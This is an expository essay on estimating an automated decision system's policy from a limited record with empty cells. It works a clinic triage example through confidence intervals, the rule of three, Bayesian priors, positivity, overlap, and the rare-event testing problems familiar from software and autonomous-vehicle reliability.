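# Estimating how a system decides from limited data when some situations were never observed

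## The problem: a record of decisions with gaps in it

Many organisations now leave some decisions to software, such as which patients need a specialist or which requests a chatbot should refuse. People who rely on such a system want to predict what it will do next, but they often have little to go on except a record of its past decisions. AI safety researchers have proved theorems about how much past behaviour reveals about future behaviour. Several of these theorems assume exact knowledge of the probabilities behind the behaviour, which only an endless record could supply. Real records are finite, so they leave each probability somewhat uncertain. They also usually have gaps, because some situations never came up or the system never took some options.

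The *context*, c, is everything the system receives before it decides, and the *decision*, d, is the option it takes. The *decision probability* π(d | c) is the chance that the system takes decision d in context c. We use probabilities because many systems make different decisions when given the same input. If a system always makes the same decision in a given context, its decision probabilities are all 0 or 1. The full list of these probabilities is the system's *policy*. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) writes policies in the same way and counts "all the inputs given to the AI" as its context. A *cell* is one combination of a context and a decision in a table of observations.

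### One thousand triage decisions

Suppose a clinic has a triage system, a program that decides whether to send each arriving patient home, refer them to a specialist or prescribe a medicine. Its only inputs are the patient's age group and whether it is a weekday or a weekend. The clinic has a record of 1,000 decisions.

| Context | Send home | Refer | Prescribe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday adults | 595 | 70 | 35 | 700 |
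| Weekend adults | 266 | 14 | 0 | 280 |
| Weekday children | 16 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| Weekend children | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The observed rate of a decision is the count in its cell divided by the total for its context. The rates are easiest to use for weekday adults. Of the 700 patients in that row, 85% were sent home, 10% were referred and 5% were given a prescription.

The clinic knows only roughly how likely the system is to refer a child on a weekday, because the record includes only 20 such children. The system referred 3 of them, or 15%, compared with 10% of the adults. If it had sent one of the three home instead, the children's rate would also have been 10%.

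Weekend adults are a familiar context, with 280 patients, but the system prescribed to none of them, an observed rate of 0%. A system that prescribes to one weekend adult in a thousand would often produce the same row, so the data don't establish a rule against prescribing to adults at weekends.

For weekend children, the observed rate of every decision is 0/0, which is undefined. Unlike a rate of zero, which is some evidence that a decision is uncommon, 0/0 is no evidence of how often the decision is made. Someone who needs a referral rate for these children could use the 15% rate for weekday children, since they are also children, or the 5% rate for weekend adults, since those cases also fall on the weekend, but nothing in the table favours either choice.

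Four of the twelve cells are empty here, even though twelve is a very small number of cells. A real triage system would also receive symptoms, temperature and medical history, and each extra item multiplies the number of contexts. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University (2007) give the example of a ten-question true/false test, which has 1,024 possible answer sheets. Many of them have a probability of one in a thousand or less, so a teacher would need a very large number of students to see every sheet at least once. A language model's context is a whole text, and no record could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

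### What exact probabilities would settle

An *infinite-sample guarantee* is a conclusion that holds if someone knows the relevant probabilities exactly. Suppose the clinic knew that π(refer | weekday child) is exactly 0.15 and π(refer | weekday adult) is exactly 0.10. It could conclude that the system is more likely to refer a weekday child than a weekday adult, and this would remain true as long as the system didn't change. The table gives the same two numbers as observed rates, but the rate for children is based on just 20 children, so the conclusion is still uncertain.

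Much more ambitious guarantees have the same form. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that an agent's picture of its environment can be recovered from its choices. The method needs "unlimited exact queries" to the agent's policy. Levine lists a finite-sample version as an open problem, which is to find how many experiments it takes to recover the picture to a given accuracy when each query returns one sampled action instead of the exact probabilities.

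In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated *identification* from *estimation error*. Identification concerns what we could conclude if we knew the observable probabilities exactly. Estimation error is the difference between a probability and its estimate from a finite sample. Koopmans called exact knowledge of these probabilities "the limit approachable but not attainable by extended observation", in a passage that *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) quotes at length. Assuming exact knowledge shows which difficulties would remain without estimation error.

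Manski's simplest example of a problem that remains however large the sample becomes is missing data. An investigator draws people at random from a population, but some of them do not report their outcome. A larger sample includes more answers and more missing answers in the same proportions, so the investigator still cannot determine the population average without knowing something about why people don't respond. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), identification problems of this sort improve only with a different and better type of data, such as a survey with a higher response rate.

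For the clinic, the referral probability for weekday children is identified, because with enough of them the observed rate would approach the true probability. The only problem with 3 out of 20 is estimation error. The same is true of the prescription probability for weekend adults, where the observed rate is zero but the true probability could be zero or one in a thousand. Whether the referral probability for weekend children is identified depends on why the record contains none. If they do sometimes come and the clinic happened to see none, a longer record will fill the row. If the clinic turns children away at weekends, the row will stay empty however long the record is, and π(refer | weekend child) is not identified unless a further assumption ties it to the other rows.

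Keeping the questions apart has limits. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) credits the separation with much of what econometricians now understand, but also asks whether it helps someone who must act on a sample of fixed size, as the clinic's manager must. On Saturday morning, it makes little practical difference whether an endless record would have filled the row for weekend children, because that row is empty in the record the manager has.

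### Independent draws and confidence intervals

Drawing any conclusion about π(d | c) from the counts requires an assumption about how the record came about. The usual assumption is that its entries are *independent draws from one distribution*. Independence means that someone who already knew all the probabilities could not predict one visit any better after hearing about another. "One distribution" means that those probabilities stayed the same from the first patient to the last.

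Both parts of the assumption can fail. Three siblings who arrive together with the same infection are hardly three separate pieces of evidence about when children come to the clinic. If the supplier updated the software after the five-hundredth patient, the observed rates combine the behavior of two systems and may not match either one. When the assumption holds, the laws of large numbers imply that the observed rates in a context approach the true decision probabilities as the number of patients in that context grows.

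Statisticians often express how far off an estimate may be with a *95% confidence interval*, a range of values computed from the sample. The 95% describes the method used to compute the range. If the clinic could collect its record again and again under the same conditions and apply a valid method each time, the intervals would contain the true probability in at least 95% of the repetitions, though some popular methods achieve this only approximately. The interval that the clinic actually has either contains the true probability or doesn't, and the 95% is not the chance that it does.

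The claim also covers only estimation error. If the entries depended on one another, an interval that assumes independence may be far too narrow. If the clinic installs different software next month, an interval for the old system's referral probability may be correct but useless for predicting what the new system will do. The interval doesn't widen to account for either problem, because it is calculated from the counts alone.

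### Zeros, positivity and distribution shift

A cell can be empty for two reasons. A *sampling zero* is empty by chance, although its probability is positive. A *structural zero* is empty because the combination cannot occur under the conditions of observation. *The Problem of Zeros*, a section of a textbook on logistic regression, gives the classic example of a structural zero, the count of hysterectomies among men in a table of surgery by sex.

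Rules can produce structural zeros, as biology can. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of a patient who arrives more than 24 hours after a stroke, whom current guidelines generally exclude from clot-dissolving treatment. The triage clinic could have a similar rule. Perhaps it has no pharmacist at weekends and has therefore switched off the option to prescribe. The zero among 280 weekend adults would then be structural. An endless record would correctly put the probability at zero under present conditions, but it would not show what the system would do if the clinic hired a weekend pharmacist and switched the option back on.

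*Positivity* is the assumption that every relevant decision has a positive chance of being observed in every relevant context. When it holds, no relevant cell is a structural zero, and a long enough record would fill every relevant cell. Epidemiologists rely on this assumption when they compare treatments. In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) classify a treatment that is impossible for some group of patients as a problem of identification, and a treatment that is possible but missing from the sample as a problem of estimation. An action that is impossible in the population will be missing from every sample, but an action missing from a sample may still be possible.

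Their worked example has a group of 15 people who all took some action. They then imagine two populations that the sample could have come from. In one, people of this kind cannot go without the action. In the other, one in a hundred of them does, but the sample happened to miss these people. The data fit both populations, so only background knowledge can distinguish them. The clinic, for example, could call the supplier once to ask whether the weekend option exists, which would help more than counting many more weekends.

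Positivity is harder to satisfy when a system decides well. If a program always takes the option with the best expected result, the record contains only one option for each context that comes up. Bellot and colleagues assume positivity and acknowledge that it excludes fully deterministic policies from the data. They suggest that the assumption may be reasonable for a system that tries things out for a while before it settles on a course of action. That description fits some training processes better than a finished product used in a clinic.

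It is also easy to get a wrong answer by leaving the assumption unstated. In 2019, Lee and colleagues published an algorithm for deciding which causal effects are identified, and claimed that it was correct and complete without taking positivity into account. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) argues that their results no longer hold once positivity is assumed.

Even a full table describes only the conditions under which its data were collected. A *distribution shift* is a difference between those conditions and the ones in which the system is used. If the clinic begins to admit children at weekends, that is a shift, even if the software is unchanged. When c includes everything the system receives and the system stays the same, π(d | c) stays the same too, and only the frequency of each context changes. Contexts with little or no data may then matter a great deal. Most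 records leave out part of the input, however, so the observed rates can also change. For example, a system might receive each patient's exact age while the record lists only "adult". If weekend adults became older on average, the system might refer a larger share of them, and the record would show the rise but not the reason for it.

In a medical example from Bellot and colleagues, a developer trains a treatment system mainly on young patients, 40% of whom have high blood pressure. A hospital considers using it for older patients, 90% of whom have it.

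### Two ways to predict

An observer can predict the row for weekend children in two ways. One is to extrapolate past frequencies, estimating π(d | c) from what the system did in context c, or in other contexts that seem similar, and expecting it to keep deciding that way. This requires no opinion about why the system decides as it does. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) develops a formal version, with minimal models that predict an agent's actions from its inputs. One variant covers only the inputs that arise when the agent and its environment interact. Predicting the response to any other input requires something besides the frequencies.

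The other way is to infer beliefs and goals from the decisions and work out what they imply in the new context. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a bear hibernates *as if* it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Someone who describes the bear this way can guess how it would behave in a warmer climate that no bear has lived through. Describing the bear this way doesn't require any claim about what goes on in its head. Similarly, a system's *world model* is the causal account of its environment that its choices can be described as following.

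Levine shows how such an inference can work in a small case. An agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one cures the patient. The experimenter gradually raises the probability that the factor is present. At some point, an agent that chooses optimally switches treatments. If the experimenter knows that the agent's goal is to cure the patient, then the agent must consider the two treatments equally good at the switching point. From that equality, the experimenter can derive the agent's implicit estimates of how well the treatments work and use them to make predictions for situations in which nobody has observed the agent's choices.

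The example depends on knowing the goal. Levine points out that when an observer has to infer both the goal and the world model from behaviour, many pairs fit equally well. In the triage table, the system refers 10% of adults on weekdays and 5% at weekends. Its world model may be that specialists are hard to reach at weekends, so a referral does less good then. In that case, weekend children should also get fewer referrals than weekday children. Or its world model may be that the adults who come at weekends are less ill, which implies nothing about children. Both explanations fit the rows for adults, and there is no row for weekend children to test them against. Bellot and colleagues address this ambiguity by deriving bounds that hold for every world model compatible with the data, given exact probabilities and some assumptions about the system's competence and goal.

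## Estimating a decision's probability in a context that was observed

The clinic's record covers three contexts in which the triage system made decisions: weekday adults, weekend adults and weekday children. The observed rate in each cell is an estimate of π(d | c), and the number of patients behind it determines how far off it could be. Suppose that p is the true probability of a referral in some context and that the decisions are independent. The chance that the system refers exactly k of n patients is then

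C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients from n. This is the *binomial distribution*. It leads from a probability to the counts that the probability tends to produce. Estimation runs the other way, from a count to the probabilities that could plausibly have produced it.

### Exact intervals

Clopper and Pearson published the standard method in 1934. For the 3 referrals among 20 weekday children, it gives a 95% interval for p of 3.2% to 37.9%. As p rises above the observed 15%, a count as low as 3 becomes less likely, and the upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of 3 or fewer referrals has dropped to 2.5%. The lower limit is the value below 15% at which the chance of 3 or more referrals has dropped to 2.5%. For the 70 referrals among 700 weekday adults, the interval is 7.9% to 12.5%.

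A *Clopper–Pearson interval* misses the true probability only when the count is unusually high or low. The procedure limits the chance of each to 2.5%, whatever the true probability is. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial formula rather than an approximation. The interval is somewhat wider than it needs to be because counts are whole numbers, so the chances are usually below 2.5% rather than equal to it.

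With these intervals, the clinic can't tell whether the system treats children differently from adults on weekdays. A system that referred 10% of children would refer 3 or more out of 20 about 32% of the time. The width of the interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes about four times as many patients.

### When the count is zero

The system prescribed to none of the 280 weekend adults. If its true probability of prescribing is p, the chance of a run of n patients without a prescription is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level, set this chance to 5%:

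(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, and for 280 patients it gives an upper limit of about 1.1%. If the true probability were one in a thousand, well below that limit, all 280 patients would go without a prescription about 76% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is slightly higher, at 1.3%, because that method allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on the upper side.

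An upper limit on p doesn't provide a best guess, and 0% is a poor one for a decision that may merely be uncommon. Bayesian statistics provides a guess by starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about p before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data gives a *posterior*, which describes what that person should believe afterwards. Laplace started from a uniform prior, under which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With this prior, after s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). This formula, called the *rule of succession*, gives the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

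Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. He wanted a rule for choosing priors that would lead to the same conclusions whether it was applied to the probability or to a transformation of it, such as the odds. For a binomial count, his prior amounts to adding half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure.

| Count | Observed rate | Laplace | Jeffreys |
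|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 700 | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 3 of 20 | 15.0% | 18.2% | 16.7% |
| 0 of 280 | 0.0% | 0.35% | 0.18% |

The choice of prior hardly matters for 70 out of 700, but for 0 out of 280 Laplace's estimate is twice that of Jeffreys, even though both priors are meant to express ignorance. Someone with real information could arrive at an estimate that differs from both by much more. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplier has switched off weekend prescriptions, and otherwise has a uniform prior. Seeing no prescriptions among the 280 patients would raise that 50% to about 99.6%, and the manager's probability that the next weekend adult gets a prescription would be about 1 in 80,000, compared with Laplace's 1 in 282. The data fit the manager's prior much better, since 280 patients without a prescription had about a 50% chance under that prior and only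 a 1 in 281 chance under Laplace's. But a prior that put even more weight on a probability of exactly zero would fit better still, so the good fit doesn't show that the manager had grounds for the 50%.

### Claims about every cell

Each of these intervals is valid for a single cell, but the clinic might want to claim that the intervals for all nine cells in the three observed contexts contain their true probabilities. If each interval had a 5% chance of missing and the misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be 37%. The same problem arises when someone searches the table for the most striking cell and reports only that one, since any of the nine could have been the one selected.

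The *Bonferroni correction* deals with this by dividing the permitted error among the cells. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. If each of the nine intervals has at most a 5%/9 ≈ 0.56% chance of missing, the chance that any of them misses is at most 5%. So the clinic computes 99.44% intervals instead of 95% ones.

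| Cell | Count | Interval for this cell alone | Interval when all nine must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday adults, refer | 70 of 700 | 7.9% to 12.5% | 7.1% to 13.5% |
| Weekday children, refer | 3 of 20 | 3.2% to 37.9% | 1.4% to 47.2% |
| Weekend adults, prescribe | 0 of 280 | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 2.1% |

With the correction, the number of observations needed per cell grows slowly as the number of cells increases. For a zero count, the correction replaces the 3 in the rule of three with ln(20m), where m is the number of cells. This is about 5.2 for nine cells, 9.9 for a thousand and 16.8 for a million, so a table with a million cells needs fewer than six times as many observations per cell as a single cell would. The main difficulty with a million cells is getting hundreds of observations in every one.

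### Cases that come in groups

All of these calculations assume that the decisions are independent. Suppose the system also reads symptoms, which the record leaves out, and the 280 weekend adults came from care homes in 28 minibuses of ten. If everyone on a bus often had the same complaint, the system would tend to make the same decision for all ten, so the tenth passenger would add much less information than the first.

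Survey statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would be about as informative as the clustered ones. For groups of equal size m it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between decisions in the same group. If ρ is 0.2, the 280 adults are worth about 100 independent ones and the rule of three gives an upper limit of roughly 3%. If ρ is 1, so that everyone on a bus always gets the same decision, they are worth 28 and the limit is about 10%.

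The clinic can't estimate ρ from this row. The usual correction for clustering compares how outcomes vary within groups and between them, but all 280 outcomes here are the same. Any value of ρ has to come from somewhere else, such as the decisions to refer, which did vary.

An evaluator who asks a chatbot 50 questions ten times each has 500 answers. The ten answers to each question help estimate π(d | c) for that question, because each is a fresh draw in the same context. But for a claim about questions of that general kind, the evaluator has a sample of 50 questions, and asking the same ones another ten times would do little to improve the estimate.

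### The normal approximation in small evaluations

Many published error bars for language models come from a simpler formula. The *central limit theorem* implies that the average of a large number of independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. This gives a 95% interval of p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate. The interval for the 3 in 20 children runs from −0.6% to 30.6%, which includes impossible negative rates. The interval for the 0 in 280 adults runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never prescribes at weekends.

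Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula in simulations where they knew the model's true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and generated 200 sets of results for each one at each of four sample sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also fell short of 95%.

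The formula does much worse with rare events than its average over all accuracies suggests. If a model does something 1% of the time and an evaluator runs 100 independent tests, there is a 37% chance of seeing no cases. The interval then contains only zero and excludes the true rate, so the formula's nominal 95% coverage is actually about 63%. Safety evaluations often look for behaviour that is at least this rare.

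Small samples are common because good test questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost about $2 million to produce. It covers 25 types of contract, so there are only about 20 per type. They recommend replacing the normal formula with either the Wilson score interval, an approximation from 1927 that gives 5.2% to 36.0% for the 3 in 20 children, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They consider Clopper–Pearson needlessly wide. That is fair if the aim is to be right 95% of the time on average, but someone who wants at least 95% for every possible value of p has a reason to accept the extra width.

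The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian interval, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues tried cases where the prior and the true distribution differed, the Bayesian interval's coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal formula. In another simulation, the questions were clustered, such as several about one passage of text, and the normal formula failed even with a standard correction for clustering. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size, though this simulation also favoured the Bayesian method, because the same model had generated the data.

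### The price of ruling out rare decisions

By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 3/p cases without a single occurrence to show with 95% confidence that a decision's probability is below p. That means 3,000 cases for a probability of one in a thousand and three million for one in a million.

Engineers faced this arithmetic long before language models. Aviation safety requirements often call for a failure probability of about one in a billion. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with that probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is more than 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and a reliable estimate would need more than one failure.

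They also looked at *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers find and fix its bugs. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell steeply over the first six fixes. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement after 23 fixes, but the last of these bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

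Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly, because what matters is the number of inputs tested. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so testing can't go much faster than that. A system that gets one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same requirement. Triage software is closer to the second case. At a tenth of a second each, three million invented patients would take about three and a half days. Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also check whether each output is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. The clinic doesn't need this check if it only wants to know how often the system prescribes, because it can count prescriptions without judging them.

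Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an observer starts with a prior that treats all failure rates alike and then sees a program run for some time without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for at least that long again without failing. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would need to have already watched a billion. Laplace's rule gives almost the same result for the clinic: after 280 weekend adults without a prescription, the chance that none of the next 280 will receive one is 281/561, or just over 50%.

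They admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. So they asked what an observer would have to believe before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already believe the chance is 46%, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

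The same problem arises when autonomous cars are tested on public roads. Human drivers in the United States had a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. The calculation applies the rule of three to miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

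| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than that of human drivers (no failures in the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20% below that of human drivers (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

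*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates in the billions of miles for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The 275 million figure comes from the binomial formula, so this criticism does not apply to it. The 8.8 and 11 billion figures do use the normal distribution, but each corresponds to nearly 100 expected deaths, enough for the approximation to be reasonable, and a better formula would not make either test practical.

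### Evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nothing is known about a car except how far it has driven. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a co-author of a reply to them objected that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence in it before it reaches the road. The reply, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), tries to count that earlier confidence as evidence without exaggerating it.

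An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Engineers rarely have good reason to specify that much detail, and when a test produces no failures, the details they invent can determine the result. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the engineer states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below a design target ε, and a lower limit on any vehicle's failure rate. Infinitely many priors fit these constraints, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car's safety after the test.

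For a test of n miles without a failure, the worst case is easy to describe. It puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε, the highest rate that still meets the target. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the rate that the test is meant to rule out, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to catch. The confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is then

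θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

If p is the human death rate and ε is one hundredth of it, an engineer who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the target (θ = 90%) needs about 69 million failure-free miles to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Kalra and Paddock's fleet could drive that in a little over three years. With θ at 50%, the requirement is 273 million miles, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's. With θ at 10%, it rises to 476 million. The reduction at 90% comes entirely from the engineer's earlier confidence, so the argument depends on how good the reasons for that confidence are.

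Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving θ partly from history, by asking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini had earlier considered this kind of evidence and found it weak. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, the rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed, so reaching 90% takes eight successes. For the car, each success would be a vehicle known to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, and showing this for one vehicle from driving data alone would take about 27.5 billion failure-free miles.

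Some designs offer a better source of confidence. A car may have a simple safety subsystem that stops it when something goes wrong, and engineers may be able to verify that subsystem with conventional methods even if they can't verify the machine-learning software that does the driving. Similar evidence could exist for a language model or the clinic's triage system only if it has such a part.

The basic method also assumes that the failure rate per mile is constant and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. But manufacturers keep updating their software, and traffic differs from place to place. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a car that changes or moves to a new environment, which requires prior beliefs about how the old and new failure rates are related. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the chance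 of a failure depend on whether the previous run failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a way to use the method during a gradual release, in which a manufacturer starts with limited operation while the evidence is weak and expands only as safe miles accumulate.

### Sampling the thin contexts

The clinic has precise estimates for weekday adults but a very poor one for weekday children, because they make up only 2% of its patients. It would have to wait for about 20,000 visits to see 400 of them. If it can run the software on test cases, it needs only 380 of them to reach 400. If the system then referred 60 of the 400, again 15%, the interval would shrink from 3.2%–37.9% to 11.6%–18.9%.

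This is *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the population into groups and choosing how many cases to take from each. To work out an overall rate, the clinic must then multiply the rate in each context by that context's share of patients and add up the results. If it instead pooled the 380 extra children with everyone else, children would make up 29% of the data even though they are only 2% of the patients.

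How many cases to sample from each group depends on what the clinic wants to know. For the overall referral rate with the present mix of patients, uncertainty about children hardly matters. Their rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, but because they are only 2% of patients, this adds less than 0.2 points to the standard error of the overall rate. If the clinic merged with a children's hospital and half its patients became weekday children, the same uncertainty would contribute 4 points, far more than all other sources combined. A manager who wants each group treated properly has reason to sample children heavily in either case.

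Test cases must also resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in testing predicts its reliability in use only if the test inputs are statistically representative of those it will meet. If the real system reads symptoms, testing it on 400 invented children with textbook infections may give a precise but inaccurate estimate. Stratifying also doesn't make a rare decision more common within a context, so ruling out a one-in-a-million prescription for weekday children would still take three million weekday test cases. The clinic would need fewer if it could direct its tests towards the cases most likely to produce that prescription, as importance sampling does.

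## Why combinations go unobserved, and how often new ones will appear

Extra test cases can fill a row with little data only if someone knows the row exists. The clinic could pick out weekday children because its table has just four contexts. If the table described each patient more fully, most of its rows would be empty, and there would be far too many to test one by one.

Some empty cells are sampling zeros, which become rarer as the record grows. If one patient in 500 were a weekend child, a record of 1,000 patients would include no weekend children 13.5% of the time. A record of 3,000 would include none only 0.25% of the time.

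### Counting the cells

A longer record helps much less when the contexts become more detailed. If the triage system also reads a list of symptoms, each marked present or absent, every symptom on the list doubles the number of possible contexts.

| Symptoms on the list | Contexts | Cells | Average patients per context in a record of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 | 250 |
| 5 | 128 | 384 | 7.8 |
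| 10 | 4,096 | 12,288 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 4,194,304 | 12,582,912 | 0.0002 |

Each patient fills at most one cell, so with ten symptoms, 1,000 patients leave at least 92% of the cells empty and at least three quarters of the contexts without any patients.

These percentages can make the problem look worse than it is. A few common complaints may account for most visits, while hardly anyone arrives with all ten symptoms. For predicting the system's decisions, the total probability of the empty contexts matters more than their number, and we can estimate that total from a record.

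### When the context nearly settles the decision

Describing contexts in more detail also makes each decision easier to predict, so the system may almost always choose the same option in a given context. Epidemiologists meet this problem when they compare treated and untreated patients. They call the probability of treatment given a patient's recorded features the *propensity score*. If a system has only two options, the propensity score is π(d | c) for one of them.

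Positivity requires the propensity score to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Many methods for estimating treatment effects need *strict overlap*, which keeps the score between some fixed η and 1 − η, for example between 10% and 90%. The variance of these estimates includes terms divided by the probability of each treatment, so it can grow without limit as that probability approaches zero. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) showed that strict overlap is a very demanding assumption when there are many features.

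To see why, suppose a simplified clinic's system refers half of all patients and sends the other half home. Each symptom is present in 60% of the patients it refers and 40% of those it sends home, and within each group the symptoms are independent. Each symptom that is present then multiplies the odds of a referral by 1.5, and each absent one divides them by 1.5. If the list has five symptoms, a patient with all of them has a referral probability of 88%. With six, the probability is 92%, which is outside the 10% to 90% range that strict overlap at 10% requires. With 100 symptoms, each weakly informative on its own, only about 6% of patients have a referral probability within that range.

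Strict overlap can therefore survive a long list of features only if they reveal very little about the decision on average. D'Amour and colleagues measure this by comparing the average value of each feature in the two groups. When the two decisions are equally common, the difference, averaged over p features, is at most

√(V · B / p), where B = 1/(η(1 − η)) − 4.

V measures how strongly the features vary together. For independent yes/no features it is at most 1/4, so with η at 10% the limit on the average difference is about 1.33/√p. That is 13 percentage points with 100 features and 1.3 points with 10,000. In the simplified clinic every symptom differs by 20 points, which exceeds the limit when there are 100 symptoms.

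Another way to see the result is through the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how well the features together distinguish the two groups. Strict overlap at 10% caps it at about 1.76 in the balanced case, however many features there are. The divergence is the sum of the nonnegative amounts that each feature adds to the ones before it, so with p features the average contribution is at most 1.76/p. These limits apply to the true probabilities rather than a sample, so collecting more patients doesn't change them.

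Overlap can still hold when there are many features. If 100 symptoms all reflect one underlying illness, V grows with the number of features, so the limit doesn't shrink. The system may also ignore most of its inputs, or base its decision on a summary such as a severity score. Overlap in the summary is then enough for overlap in the full context. Someone who can inspect the software may know that it works this way, but a long list of features is no reason to assume it does.

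Analysts often respond to poor overlap by *trimming*, or dropping the cases where one decision is too improbable. D'Amour and colleagues found a limit on how many cases can remain. For example, if a program predicts the system's decisions with a 1% error rate, at most 1%/10% = 10% of cases can have at least a 10% probability of each decision. The clinic could use this limit to check its own system.

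### Decisions that the system never takes

If the clinic's system always made the same decision in a given context, at least eight of the twelve cells in the original table would stay empty forever. *A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation* (2018) lists deterministic treatment rules, clinical decision support systems, and large numbers of features as reasons to doubt positivity in medical data.

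None of the 280 weekend adults received a prescription. By the rule of three, this is evidence that the system rarely prescribes to them, but it is no evidence of how they would do with a prescription. Suppose the clinic also recorded whether each patient was better a week later. It would have outcomes for the 266 weekend adults sent home and the 14 referred, but none for weekend adults given a prescription. Another 1,000 weekend adults without a prescription would strengthen the evidence that the system rarely prescribes to them, but the clinic still wouldn't know whether prescriptions work for them.

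The system may avoid prescribing because it learned from data in which nobody prescribed at weekends, or because the supplier switched the option off. We could conclude that it avoids prescribing because prescriptions do harm only if it had accurate information about their effects and chose actions to benefit the patient.

Missing outcomes are a difficulty for the theorems of Bellot and colleagues, which use the effects of every decision in the training environment to bound what a system prefers in a new one. If the context contains everything that affects the choice, the probability of seeing context c, decision d and outcome y together is

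P(c) · π(d | c) · P(y | c, d).

An observer who knows this probability can find the last factor by dividing it by the first two. If π(d | c) is zero, the calculation gives 0/0, which is why the theorems need positivity.

Positivity is hard to reconcile with another of the theorems' assumptions, that the system chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to its own world model. Unless two options tie exactly, such a system has a deterministic policy, which positivity rules out. Once the system stops exploring, observers can learn nothing more from its behaviour about the effects of the options it doesn't choose. Data on those effects would have to come from its training logs, which a clinic that buys a finished product may never see.

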